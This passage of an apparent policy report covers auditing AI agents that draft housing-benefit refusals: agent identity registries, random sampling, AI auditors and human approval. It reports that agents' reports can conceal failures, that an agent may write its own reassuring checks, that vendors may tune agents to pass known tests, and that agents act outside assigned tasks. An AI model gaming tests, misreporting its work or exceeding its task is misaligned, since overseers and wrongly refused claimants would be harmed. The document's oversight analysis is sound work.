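This fails if the agent borrows an official's login. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that the practice has quickly become common. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. In the housing case, if the agent used the official's account, the document store would record that the official had opened the March payslip. An auditor might then conclude that the official had checked it, when only the agent had.

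If the agency discovers the back-pay error in May, it can revoke version 7.1's permissions, after which other systems should refuse that version's requests. Revocation is more complicated when agents share tools. VERA, a method described in the access-control survey, treats delegations as a network and cancels individual links. The agency could use it to cancel the housing team's link to a shared document reader without cutting off the disability team.

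Short expiry times help because a stolen credential soon stops working. NIST notes that many agents run only briefly and says their credentials should be just as short-lived. But the registry has to keep its records after the credentials expire. If it lists only running agents, an auditor who looks up the identifier in December will find nothing. If the agency overwrites the record at each upgrade, the auditor may find version 7.4 and wrongly assume that it handled the claim.

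Revocation also doesn't help people the agent has already refused. The agency would have to use the identifiers to find and reopen those cases.

### False identifiers and privacy

An identifier is useful evidence only if it belongs to the agent that presents it. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks: altering an identifier on its way to the recipient, inventing one and attributing it to a real issuer, and attaching a genuine identifier to a different agent. Encrypted connections, digital signatures and methods that tie an identifier to a particular output can defend against these. Theft remains a problem, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out. Many agents use fixed keys that work for anyone who has a copy, and organisations often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

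These defences don't show whether the issuer is honest or careful. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the document describing the original. A registry record could be genuine and correctly signed but link to a similarly outdated description. If the housing agency runs its own registry, it could change a record after a complaint, so the registry needs the same protection against tampering as the log. Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to rely on an identifier as their only evidence.

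Privacy limits how widely an agency should share identifiers. Flanagan worries that services could use them to link a person's activities in different areas of life. For example, someone might use an agent to look for affordable housing, manage an illness and search for a new job. If each service received the same identifier, anyone who combined the services' records could learn a great deal about that person, including the person's goals.

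The risk is smaller when the agent belongs to the agency, because its identifier needn't refer to the claimant. It grows if several agencies use one identifier for everything they do on a person's behalf. A new random identifier for each claim would prevent most of this linking. The agency could record which identifier goes with which claimant in its own files, where an authorised auditor could find it.

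### From proposals to working registries

In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* concluded that identity systems for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to judge whether they would work at scale. Official work has made limited progress since then.

NIST proposed a project in February 2026 to show how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents. In its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST asked the public what information an agent's identity needs, whether that identity should be permanent or change with each task, and how an organisation should connect an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. The project would produce a practical guide based on examples built in NIST's laboratories.

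The project suits the housing agent fairly well, because its possible uses include an agent that helps staff and recommends decisions. But Booth and colleagues exclude retrieval-augmented generation, the design behind Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals. A state that followed the guide could therefore leave out draft rulings like Nevada's, even though they affect people's benefits just as an agent's recommendations do. NIST was still setting out principles in October, when it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

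Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations give agents their own identities and record the authority that people delegate to them. Compliance is voluntary, and the framework doesn't set up a national registry.

Companies have moved faster on payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists protocols that let agents make purchases, from Google, from OpenAI and Stripe, and from Visa. Google's protocol uses a hash to link a user's signed approval to the exact contents of a transaction. Public bodies could use the same method. If an official's approval included the hash of the draft refusal, nobody could later attach the approval to a different draft.

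The paper's own proposal is closer to what government needs. An organisation would check an agent's authority against the same record it uses for its human staff, and keep each version of that record. Many public bodies already have a list of which posts may make each kind of decision. If an agency added its agents to that list, an auditor could check officials and agents in the same place.

Public bodies may be harder to persuade to adopt these tools than merchants were. A merchant who accepts an order from an unauthorised agent may lose money, so merchants have a reason to check. A claimant can't refuse to deal with a government agent that has no identifier, and the agency loses little if nobody can trace the decision to reject a claim. Public bodies will probably adopt the tools only if the law or their auditor requires it.

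*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that governments might also want summary statistics based on agent identifiers, which could show how widely agents operate in high-risk settings. The housing agency could count the decisions that carry each identifier and publish monthly totals in the public register without releasing anyone's file. These totals would supply the case counts that the US inventory lacks.

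*Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a federated system in which several registrars issue identities and no single organisation controls them all. This could help when one agency's agent requests records from another agency.

None of this work shows that any government runs an agent registry in production for administrative decisions. The UAE's FedAI platform could become one if it gives every agent an identifier. An agency might also keep a list without announcing it, since NIST says many technology vendors are building registries for agents, so an auditor should ask each agency directly whether it has one.

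### Tracing the housing refusal

The claimant starts tracing the decision from the notice and may get no further. The notice doesn't mention an agent, so the claimant has no particular reason to consult a register.

Suppose the claimant searches the register anyway and finds the agency's entry. It lists a contact address and an AI assistant that drafts some housing decisions. Without access to the agency's files, the claimant can't tell whether the assistant handled this claim, because officials may still process some claims by hand. The agency could easily fix both this gap and the earlier one by printing the register number on every notice that an agent helped to prepare.

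An auditor can get further by using the case number on the notice to find the log. Without an agent registry, entry 2 gives only the versions of the model, the prompt and the rules. The auditor would have to ask the agency who was responsible for the agent and what it was allowed to open, and months later nobody may remember.

The auditor can look up both answers in the registry. The owner is the head of housing claims. The agent had permission to read any payslip, so no access rule prevented it from using the one from February. Entry 4 shows that the agent found that payslip and dropped it, so wider permissions would not fix the problem.

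The identifier also helps the auditor find other people whose claims the same version may have wrongly refused. If version 7.1 ran with prompt 12 for three months, and the agency refuses claims at a steady rate, the auditor can narrow the search from a year's 200,000 refusals to about 50,000.

But the refusal could be wrong even if every field in the registry record is right. The agent was genuine, ran the approved version and stayed within its permissions. The auditor has to return to the payslip to find the mistake. Searching the 50,000 logs for back pay would then find other cases of this error, but it would miss refusals that the same version got wrong for reasons nobody has noticed yet.

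## How can an auditor check a million decisions?

To find errors nobody has noticed, an auditor can draw decisions at random and decide each one again from the evidence. A few thousand cases can give a good estimate of how many of the million are wrong.

### How many cases to check

The usual formula for the size of a random sample is:

n = z²p(1−p)/e²

Here n is the number of cases to check, p is the share of decisions the auditor expects to be wrong, and e is the acceptable margin of error. The value of z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95 per cent. At that level, if the auditor drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would give an error rate within e of the true one.

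Suppose 10 per cent of the housing agency's 200,000 refusals are wrong, and the auditor wants to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. The auditor would need a sample of about 3,460 refusals (1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01²). At half an hour each, deciding them again would take about 1,730 hours, roughly a year's work for one official.

The size of the caseload hardly affects the sample needed. Adjusting for a total of only 200,000 refusals reduces the sample to about 3,400, and for ten million refusals it would still be about 3,460. The cost depends mainly on precision, because halving the margin of error quadruples the sample. A margin of half a point requires about 13,800 cases, while a margin of five points requires only 138. An auditor who does not know the likely error rate can assume 50 per cent, which requires the largest sample, and check about 9,600 cases for a margin of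 one point.

Even if a random sample contains no errors, the full set of decisions may contain many. Under the rule of three, if an auditor finds no errors in n random cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. If the error rate is p, the chance that all n cases are correct is (1−p)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If the auditor checks 3,000 decisions and finds nothing wrong, the rate could still be 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 wrong decisions in a million.

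### One fault repeated in many cases

This arithmetic is the same whether people or software made the decisions, but an agent's errors are more likely to cluster. An official who misreads back pay affects only the claims they handle, while an agent with the same fault could misread every similar claim the agency receives.

Suppose 2,000 claimants who regularly earned less than 1,800 a month had a one-off back payment during the year, and the agent refused them all. They account for 0.2 per cent of the million decisions, so a random sample of 1,000 decisions would include two of them on average, with about a 13.5 per cent chance of including none (0.998 to the power of 1,000). But they account for 1 per cent of refusals, so a random sample of 1,000 refusals would include ten on average, with about a one in 23,000 chance of including none.

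An auditor may not see a pattern in ten cases. If 10 per cent of refusals are wrong, the sample contains about 100 wrong refusals, and the auditor has to notice that ten of them have the same cause. Noting the log entry where each case went wrong helps. If ten cases failed at entry 6 and all had back pay in entry 5, the pattern would be hard to overlook, and the agency could then search its logs for the other 1,990. An agent that misreads back pay in only three cases out of ten is harder to catch, because its correct readings make the wrong ones look like accidents.

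Faults can also appear suddenly. Suppose a faulty model version is in use for one week, and 30 per cent of that week's refusals are wrong instead of the usual 10 per cent. This would raise the annual error rate by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. But if the auditor spreads the 3,460 checks evenly over the year, about 67 fall in that week, and about 20 of those refusals would be wrong instead of the usual seven. To see the jump, the auditor has to compare results by week or by model version.

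### Sampling where errors are likely

Sampling only refusals is a step towards stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides decisions into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each result by the group's size.

Errors can be concentrated in a small group of decisions, as they were in American unemployment benefits. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief from a workers' advocacy group, reports that 11.26 per cent of refusals for insufficient past earnings were wrong in 2023. The rate was 56 per cent where the state had looked at the claimant's earnings again but hadn't applied the alternative earnings periods that many states allow. These cases made up 7 per cent of the refusals but about 36 per cent of the wrong ones. The error rate includes wrong refusals even if the state later corrected them.

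The housing agency could use the output of its document reader to divide refusals into two groups. Suppose 10,000 refusals involve a payslip with some irregular payment, and the other 190,000 don't. The auditor checks 500 from each group and finds 150 errors in the first and 45 in the second. Those rates, 30 and 9 per cent, imply about 3,000 wrong refusals in the small group and 17,100 in the large one, or 10 per cent overall. An auditor who ignored the group sizes and divided 195 errors by 1,000 cases would report 19.5 per cent, nearly double the true rate. With this grouping, the 500 cases from the first group would include about 100 back-pay claimants instead of ten.

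In risk-based sampling, the auditor picks cases that look suspicious, such as those where the February and March payslips show very different totals. This is a good way to find errors quickly. But if 120 of 200 suspicious refusals turn out to be wrong, the auditor still can't estimate how many of the other 199,800 refusals are wrong.

An auditor can check suspicious cases more heavily and still estimate the total number of errors by selecting cases at random with known but unequal chances. If suspicious refusals have a 1 in 10 chance of selection and all other cases a 1 in 100 chance, each error found counts as 10 in the first group and 100 in the second. US food-aid rules set a similar condition, that every household must have an "equal or known chance of being selected" (*§ 275.11 Sampling* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations). The sample still needs ordinary-looking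 cases because the signs of risk are based on faults the auditor already knows about, and checking only suspicious cases could miss others.

### Testing the agent directly

To check cases that an auditor's sample might miss, the agency can keep a set of test claims that its legal staff have already decided, and run the agent on them. The set should include rare cases, such as back pay, and cases close to the income limit. The vendor shouldn't see the test claims, or it may adjust the agent to pass them without making it better at similar claims.

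A failure is easier to explain if the auditor changes one fact at a time. The auditor might start with a payslip that the agent should approve, showing only basic pay of 1,500.

| Change to the payslip or claim | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Add a one-off 900 in back pay | Still approve |
| Raise basic pay to 2,400 | Refuse |
| Raise basic pay to 1,801 | Refuse |
| Add the back pay and use another employer's layout | Still approve |
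| Change the claimant's name | Still approve |

If the agent approves the original claim but refuses it once the back pay is added, the auditor has found the housing error in two runs. For the test with the name, the auditor doesn't need to know the correct decision, only that the name shouldn't affect it, so the agency can run this test on thousands of real claims that nobody has checked.

The auditor should run each test claim many times because the agent's answers can vary. The rule of three applies here too, so after 100 correct runs in a row, the agent could still fail on that claim about 3 per cent of the time. The pass rate on test claims doesn't measure the error rate on real ones, because the staff chose the tests and may not have thought of the next fault.

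When the agency changes the model, it can run the new version on old claims, using the evidence saved at the time. Australia's *Statement 4* asks for checks of this kind, with the aim of similar performance on the same dataset. But two versions with the same error rate can get different claims wrong. Suppose each version gets 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen claims wrong, but the new one has fixed 60 of the old errors and introduced 60 others. Over a million decisions, the new version would give about 60,000 people a wrong answer where the old one would have given the right one.

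The auditor should therefore look at which claims changed as well as the total. Running the old version twice also helps. If the two runs differ on 20 of the 1,000 claims, some of the changes under the new version are probably due to chance.

### How large benefit programmes check their decisions

Two American programmes have done this kind of sampling for years on decisions made mostly by people and ordinary software. One is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), a food aid programme that states run under federal rules. The US Department of Agriculture's *SNAP Quality Control* explains that states together review about 50,000 cases a year, interviewing households and verifying their circumstances. The department then reviews about half of them again. States must sample refusals and terminations separately from households that receive aid. They may not replace a selected household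 with another, so reviewers can't swap a difficult case for an easy one.

The other programme, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, covers unemployment benefits. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), states draw random samples every week for independent state investigators to audit. They sample payments and three kinds of refusal: those based on insufficient earnings, on how the job ended, and on other reasons, such as not looking for work. O’Rourke notes that investigators of refusals conduct new interviews and collect new data. This is slower than relying on the existing file, but that file may contain the mistake.

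The latest national rates for payments come from USDA (2026) and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*. The latest rates for refusals are older and come from O’Rourke and *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, published by FNS, the agriculture department's food-aid agency.

| Decisions | Yearly sample in a large state | Latest national result |
|---|---|---|
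| Food aid paid | At least 1,020 or 2,400 | 10.62% of benefits overpaid or underpaid, fiscal 2025 |
| Food aid refused, stopped or suspended | At least 680 or 800 | 17% of decisions wrong, 44.5% with any error, fiscal 2023 |
| Unemployment benefit paid | 480 | 12.65% of money overpaid, 0.50% underpaid, year to June 2025 |
| Unemployment benefit refused for insufficient earnings | 150 | 11.26% of refusals wrong, 2023 |

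The smaller food-aid samples are for states that promise not to use the sample size as grounds for disputing their error rates.

The 0.50 per cent figure comes from a sample of payments, so it leaves out claimants who were wrongly refused and got nothing. It therefore doesn't prove that few unemployed people lose out. O’Rourke cites a 1998 pilot study which estimated that wrong refusals might cost workers over 3 per cent of all regular state benefits paid. That estimate is old, but the housing agency would also miss wrong refusals if it audited only its approvals.

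"Error" also has more than one meaning. The 44.5 per cent for food aid includes late or unclear notices and procedural mistakes, while the decision itself was wrong in 17 per cent of cases. The gap was larger in California in 2023, where 97.45 per cent of unemployment refusals for insufficient earnings had some error but 25.58 per cent were wrong. Most of those errors were failures to follow the procedure for alternative earnings periods, and the refusal was still correct. An auditor of the housing agency should publish both rates, because a defective notice matters to someone who wants to appeal but isn't the same harm as losing the benefit.

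The samples are large enough for national figures but too small to give reliable figures for anything smaller. With 150 refusals and an error rate of 10 per cent, the margin of error is nearly five points, so a state could hardly tell whether it had improved from 12 per cent to 9. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026) breaks down the state's 1,016 reviewed payment cases by month and by 33 local offices, which leaves fewer than three cases per office each month on average. The error rate for Cibola County was 100 per cent in October, zero for the next three months, and 100 per cent again in February. The housing agency would get equally unreliable error rates if it divided one annual sample among dozens of prompt versions.

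A random sample is also reliable only if the list it comes from is accurate. The U.S. Department of Labor compares the number of refusals on each state's sampling list with totals from the state's other reports and adds a warning if they differ too much. The housing agency's auditor could compare the number of refusals on the list with the number of refusal notices sent. If the agent had closed some claims as "incomplete" without recording a refusal, those claims might not be on the list.

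### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Finding errors doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects them. The best evidence comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears veterans' appeals over disability and other benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board had a team of full-time lawyers review a random sample of 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft rulings. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme's stated goals were to measure accuracy and reduce the number of rulings overturned on appeal.

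Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, treated this as a natural experiment. The lawyers read a random selection of drafts, so the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been alike before review, and any later difference between them would be an effect of the review. Using internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016, they found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. With so many cases, their estimates were precise enough that they would probably have detected a useful improvement.

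They attribute this to a conflict between the programme's two goals. The Board used the reviews to calculate an accuracy rate, and every error the lawyers reported would have lowered it. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from the Stanford institute where Ho is a senior fellow, the Board told Congress and the public that its accuracy was between 91 and 95 per cent. Yet when the lawyers had found no error in a ruling and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back nearly three quarters of the time. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. David Ames had headed the review office and had come to doubt its value while he worked there, so he was hardly neutral, but the random selection makes it hard to attribute the main result to his views.

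The three-quarters figure covers only rulings that veterans chose to appeal, and a court may send a ruling back because the explanation is inadequate even if the outcome is right. The figure therefore doesn't show that most of the Board's rulings were wrong. If the prospect of review made judges more careful with every draft, reviewed and unreviewed cases would have improved together, and the experiment's comparison between them would not have shown the effect. Still, the review should have helped most in the drafts that the lawyers read, and it made no visible difference there.

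The Board was still sampling its drafts years later. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, reports that the Board reviewed about 137 cases a month under the older appeal rules and 164 under the newer ones. These sample sizes were reasonable, since the formula above gives 138 and 168 for a five-point margin and the Board's assumed error rates. But judges could choose not to fix an error, and the Board didn't monitor whether they fixed it. The Board had also lost data, so the accountability office couldn't verify its accuracy rates for two of the four years examined. The court sent back about 80 per cent of appealed rulings over three years.

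The housing agency could repeat this mistake by setting its staff a target of 95 per cent accuracy and letting them count their own errors. It would do better to have an outside body count them. The agency should also have to correct each wrong refusal in the sample, as states must correct the food-aid errors they find, and then search for other claimants with the same problem.

### Who supplies the correct answer

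An error rate depends on who has the final say on whether a decision was wrong. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, reviewers report only errors that they consider "undebatable", and a majority of the team and its chief must agree. The Board does this to respect judges' discretion. As a result, a ruling with a serious but arguable fault counts as accurate.

In the food-aid programme, states review their own decisions and stand to lose money if they find too many errors. Under a new federal law, states with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more will have to cover between 5 and 15 per cent of their residents' benefits, in most cases from October 2027. Federal reviewers check the states' findings. According to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, they may revise a finding if they discover an error the state missed or decide that a payment the state counted as an error was correct.

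This second review hasn't always been enough. *FNS Quality Control Process*, a federal audit of the system, found that states had used consultants and error review committees to soften individual findings instead of improving their decisions, which made the published error rate too low. USDA (2018) says the department identified concerns about the data in 2014 and suspended the error rates for fiscal 2015 and 2016 while it examined the systems in all 50 states.

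For the housing agency, two reviewers could each decide every sampled claim without seeing the agent's draft or each other's answer. Suppose they review 3,460 refusals, agree that 300 are wrong and disagree about another 90. The error rate is then between 8.7 and 11.3 per cent. That range is already wider than the two points the sampling formula allowed for, because the formula assumes every reviewer's answer is correct.

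A third reviewer could settle many of the 90, since some disagreements come from one person overlooking a line on a payslip. Others arise because the law is unclear. If an employer pays a bonus every December, reviewers may reasonably differ on whether it counts as regular income, and a majority vote wouldn't make the answer right. The agency could ask a tribunal to rule on a test case and report the unresolved claims separately until the tribunal decides.

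Auditors also benefit from knowing how often human decision-makers disagree with each other, because an agent can hardly match all of them. The accountability office recommended that the Board study how consistent its judges' decisions are. The Board rejected that recommendation but generally accepted three others.

### AI auditors and the errors they share

A second AI system could read all 200,000 refusals, which human reviewers can't. Its findings would be less reliable than theirs, but the food-aid programme has a method for combining two sets of reviews. State reviewers check a full sample of cases, federal reviewers recheck part of it, and USDA uses regression to calculate each state's error rate from both sets of findings. The housing auditor could do something similar, with the AI reviewing every refusal and people rechecking a sample.

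Suppose the AI auditor flags 6 per cent of all refusals as wrong. Human reviewers then decide 1,000 randomly chosen refusals again and find that 100 are wrong. The AI had flagged 55 of those 100 and missed 45, and it had also flagged five correct refusals, making 60 flags in total. The AI's rate in this sample is four percentage points too low, so the auditor adds four points to the original 6 per cent and estimates that 10 per cent of all refusals are wrong.

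This estimate has a margin of error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the 1,000 human checks alone, because people now have to measure only the difference between their answers and the AI's. To get within one point, the auditor would need about 1,860 human checks instead of 3,460. The reduction is smaller when the AI's answers are worse, but the estimate stays unbiased because the human sample is random.

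The greater danger is that the auditor and the agent make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI auditor normally misses 10 per cent of wrong refusals, or 2,000 of the 20,000. If it runs on the same model as the housing agent and also counts back pay as regular income, it will miss all 2,000 back-pay cases and 10 per cent of the other 18,000, 3,800 in total. Its agreement with the agent in the back-pay cases is no evidence that those refusals were right. Testing the auditor only on payslips without back pay would not reveal the extra misses.

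Using an auditing model from a different company is a sensible precaution, though it may have been trained on much of the same text and have some of the same tendencies. If the AI auditor receives the agent's finding of "regular monthly income 2,400", it may only check the sum. It should instead get the original payslip and the benefit rules, without the agent's draft, and be asked to classify each payment before it calculates anything. Ordinary code can search the logs for misread back pay more dependably, but only once somebody knows to look for that problem.

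To find errors that both systems make, people must also re-decide cases on which the two systems agree. In the example, the AI auditor flagged 12,000 refusals, of which about 11,000 were wrong. An agency that sent its staff only the flagged cases could correct those 11,000 but would not know that it had wrongly refused another 9,000 people.

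## Does approval by an official make the decision reliable?

An official's approval protects claimants only if the official can tell a bad draft from a good one, and the evidence that officials can do this is mixed. Governments often answer worries about AI agents by promising that a person will make the final decision. The IRS says this about its fraud agent, and Nevada's referees must approve every ruling that the state's tool drafts. But in the housing benefit case, an official approved the mistaken refusal.

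### Why governments want a person to decide

When a named official approves a decision, the claimant has somebody to hold responsible, and that responsibility may also make the official more careful. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and considered more information, which made them less likely to accept a computer's bad advice.

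Officials can also use discretion. Suppose the housing agency is allowed to accept a late application for a good reason, and a claimant missed the deadline because of emergency surgery. No rule can list every good reason, and many claimants would want a human to consider theirs. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, treats empathy and accountability as parts of fairness, along with preventing bias.

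Officials sometimes catch errors too. In Allegheny County, where staff use risk scores to decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff overrode many of them. Staff could compare the scores with the caller's allegations and the family's records.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* is even more optimistic, arguing that AI can help officials exercise judgment over material they couldn't otherwise take in. The Australian minister who had 213 pages of representations might have made a better decision with a tool that answered his questions about them.

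### What happens when the advice is wrong

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles. Their work is similar to that of benefits officials, but they help people apply for food aid and don't decide the claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw chatbot suggestions. The researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong, so that the chatbot's accuracy varied between caseworkers, from 53 to 100 per cent.

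On average, caseworkers got 49 per cent of answers right alone and 70 per cent with a chatbot's suggestions. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75 per cent to about 30. The size of that drop is uncertain because the comparison rests on only four questions, but wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on medium and hard questions.

The caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where zero means no relationship. Caseworkers whose chatbots were at least 96 per cent accurate answered only 76 per cent correctly on average, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

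Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission found a similar problem with bias. They asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The Commission's own account of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

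Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, by contrast, did not find automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong. In two Dutch experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, they presented a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants did show selective adherence, which means they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, in this case that a teacher from an ethnic minority would perform poorly. They did this with human advice as well. Neither effect appeared in a third study, of 1,345 civil servants, which took place soon after a Dutch scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more alert.

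These results are compatible with those from Los Angeles because the two teams made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people trust an algorithm more than an expert who gives the same advice, whereas Gosciak and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice. The second comparison matters more to the housing claimant, who loses the benefit if a wrong draft misleads the official, even if a colleague's draft would have been just as misleading.

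Training might help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy changed their judgments after seeing advice much less often than the general public did. The cadets also responded more to evidence of a system's reliability, such as its error rate. The paper does not establish that their training caused these differences, but the housing agency could easily tell its officials which kinds of payslip the agent often misreads.

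Asking people to approve an agent's actions one at a time does not guarantee reliable decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds. In one version of the test, users had approved 133 of the 148 actions that the agent carried out outside its assigned task.

### Omissions from the agent's file

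The housing official had only the agent's draft, whereas participants in the caseworker and teacher experiments had the facts of the case. The draft left out the back pay, so reviewing it for ten minutes instead of 40 seconds would not have helped.

The experiments measure whether people use contradictory evidence or their own knowledge. If an agent assembles the file and leaves out contradictory evidence, the official can't use it, so approval may be less reliable than the experiments suggest.

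The position of an official who reads only a draft closely resembles that of software developers who rely on a coding agent's plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and cites evidence that agents' reports can conceal failures. It is a position paper and draws mostly on other people's studies.

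An agent can add to the false reassurance by checking its own work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) warns that the system that acted may also write the explanation and the confidence statement that justify its action. If the housing agent added "income verified against payslip", the official would probably feel more confident, even though the agent had only repeated its mistake. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly showed records of the agent's activity, but only four clearly showed a check independent of the agent. Some systems may have such checks without describing them publicly.

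The housing agency could display the payslip beside the draft and ask the official to enter the claimant's regular income before it reveals the agent's figure. The official would then see the back pay listed separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people make their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation.

The official would still not see documents that the agent never looked for. Ordinary software could fetch the last two payslips for every claim and show them to the official. To find less predictable evidence, such as a letter about an unusual work contract, the official would need to be able to search the files or telephone the claimant.

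### Green's argument against relying on approval

Requiring a person to approve decisions may make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and guidance papers. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, though none defined it precisely.

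Green argues that most evidence shows people can't reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes. Policymakers assume people can, so they permit tools they would otherwise improve or reject. When a tool does harm, its vendor and the agency's leaders can blame the official who followed it.

His example is a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation and said that facial recognition hadn't failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The housing agency could similarly discipline the official for approving the refusal in 40 seconds, even if its managers had hired too few staff to spend longer on each case.

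Green would keep human oversight but stop treating it as a sufficient reason to adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. If the plan included human oversight, the agency would also need experimental evidence that people could oversee the algorithm and that it improved their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green thinks an agency should fix or stop using an algorithm that is safe only when officials override it often.

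The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes cases where oversight worked, including child welfare staff in Allegheny County who corrected bad advice. But it also reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. It proposes that the law require tests of human oversight, which is close to part of what Green proposes. Green also mentions the success in Allegheny County, but thinks the evidence as a whole suggests that oversight is unreliable.

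Another reply is that an official does more than catch errors. The concern for accountability and empathy in *Better together* is a good reason to have a person consider the application filed late after an operation. It is a weaker reason in the case of the claimant with back pay, because an official can't respond to circumstances that the file omits.

Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers with a chatbot did much better than caseworkers alone, so an agency that rejected the tool because people oversee it badly would lose that improvement. But the caseworkers improved by following good suggestions and were poor at rejecting bad ones, which supports Green's main point about oversight.

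His argument seems right as a warning against buying an untested agent and relying on officials to make it safe. His remedy is harder to apply to agents that change often, because each new model would need its own experiment and a public vote on every update would be impractical. The agency would need a simpler test that it could repeat.

The AI Act requires less than Green asks for. Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers of high-risk systems must enable the people who oversee them to be aware of automation bias. They also write that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness may not achieve much. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the computer's output.

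### What an auditor can measure

An auditor can see in the log how long an official spent on each case. A very short time is a useful warning, because an official can't have read a payslip and checked the rule in 40 seconds if doing both takes at least a minute. But a longer time proves little, because the official may have been on the phone. In a study by Gosciak and colleagues, caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so an auditor couldn't have told from the times that wrong suggestions were misleading them.

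Auditors learn more by checking whether officials opened the original documents. If 95 per cent of refusals went out without any official opening a payslip, the auditor would know that officials had mostly approved the agent's account of the evidence. But officials can open a document without reading it, and may do so if they know that an auditor counts clicks.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who used a language model into which researchers had inserted plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much often did not read the task properly and copied whole paragraphs. A housing auditor could check how often officials send the agent's reasons to claimants unchanged, since this may also be a sign of over-reliance.

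The override rate, the share of drafts that officials reject or change, is easy to misread. In each row below, officials override 2 per cent of 1,000 draft refusals.

| Situation | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts changed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful officials | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse agent, officials miss most errors | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
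| Worse agent, officials override at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 116 |

A high override rate can be just as misleading. In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals departed from the AI's advice in 45 per cent of cases, but they did so as often when the AI was fair as when it was biased.

Tired officials will also approve more drafts if approval takes one click but an override requires a written reason and a supervisor's signature. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason for agreement as well. An auditor should also ask what happens to officials who often disagree. *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of advice from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), says officials need the authority to act independently without fear of repercussions.

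To measure how often officials catch errors, the auditor can plant drafts with known mistakes among their ordinary work. Suppose the auditor plants 200 wrong refusals. Half contain an error visible in the draft, such as a statement that 1,700 is over the limit of 1,800. The other half omit a fact that appears only in the original documents, such as back pay. If officials stop 55 of the first kind and five of the second, they have caught 30 per cent overall.

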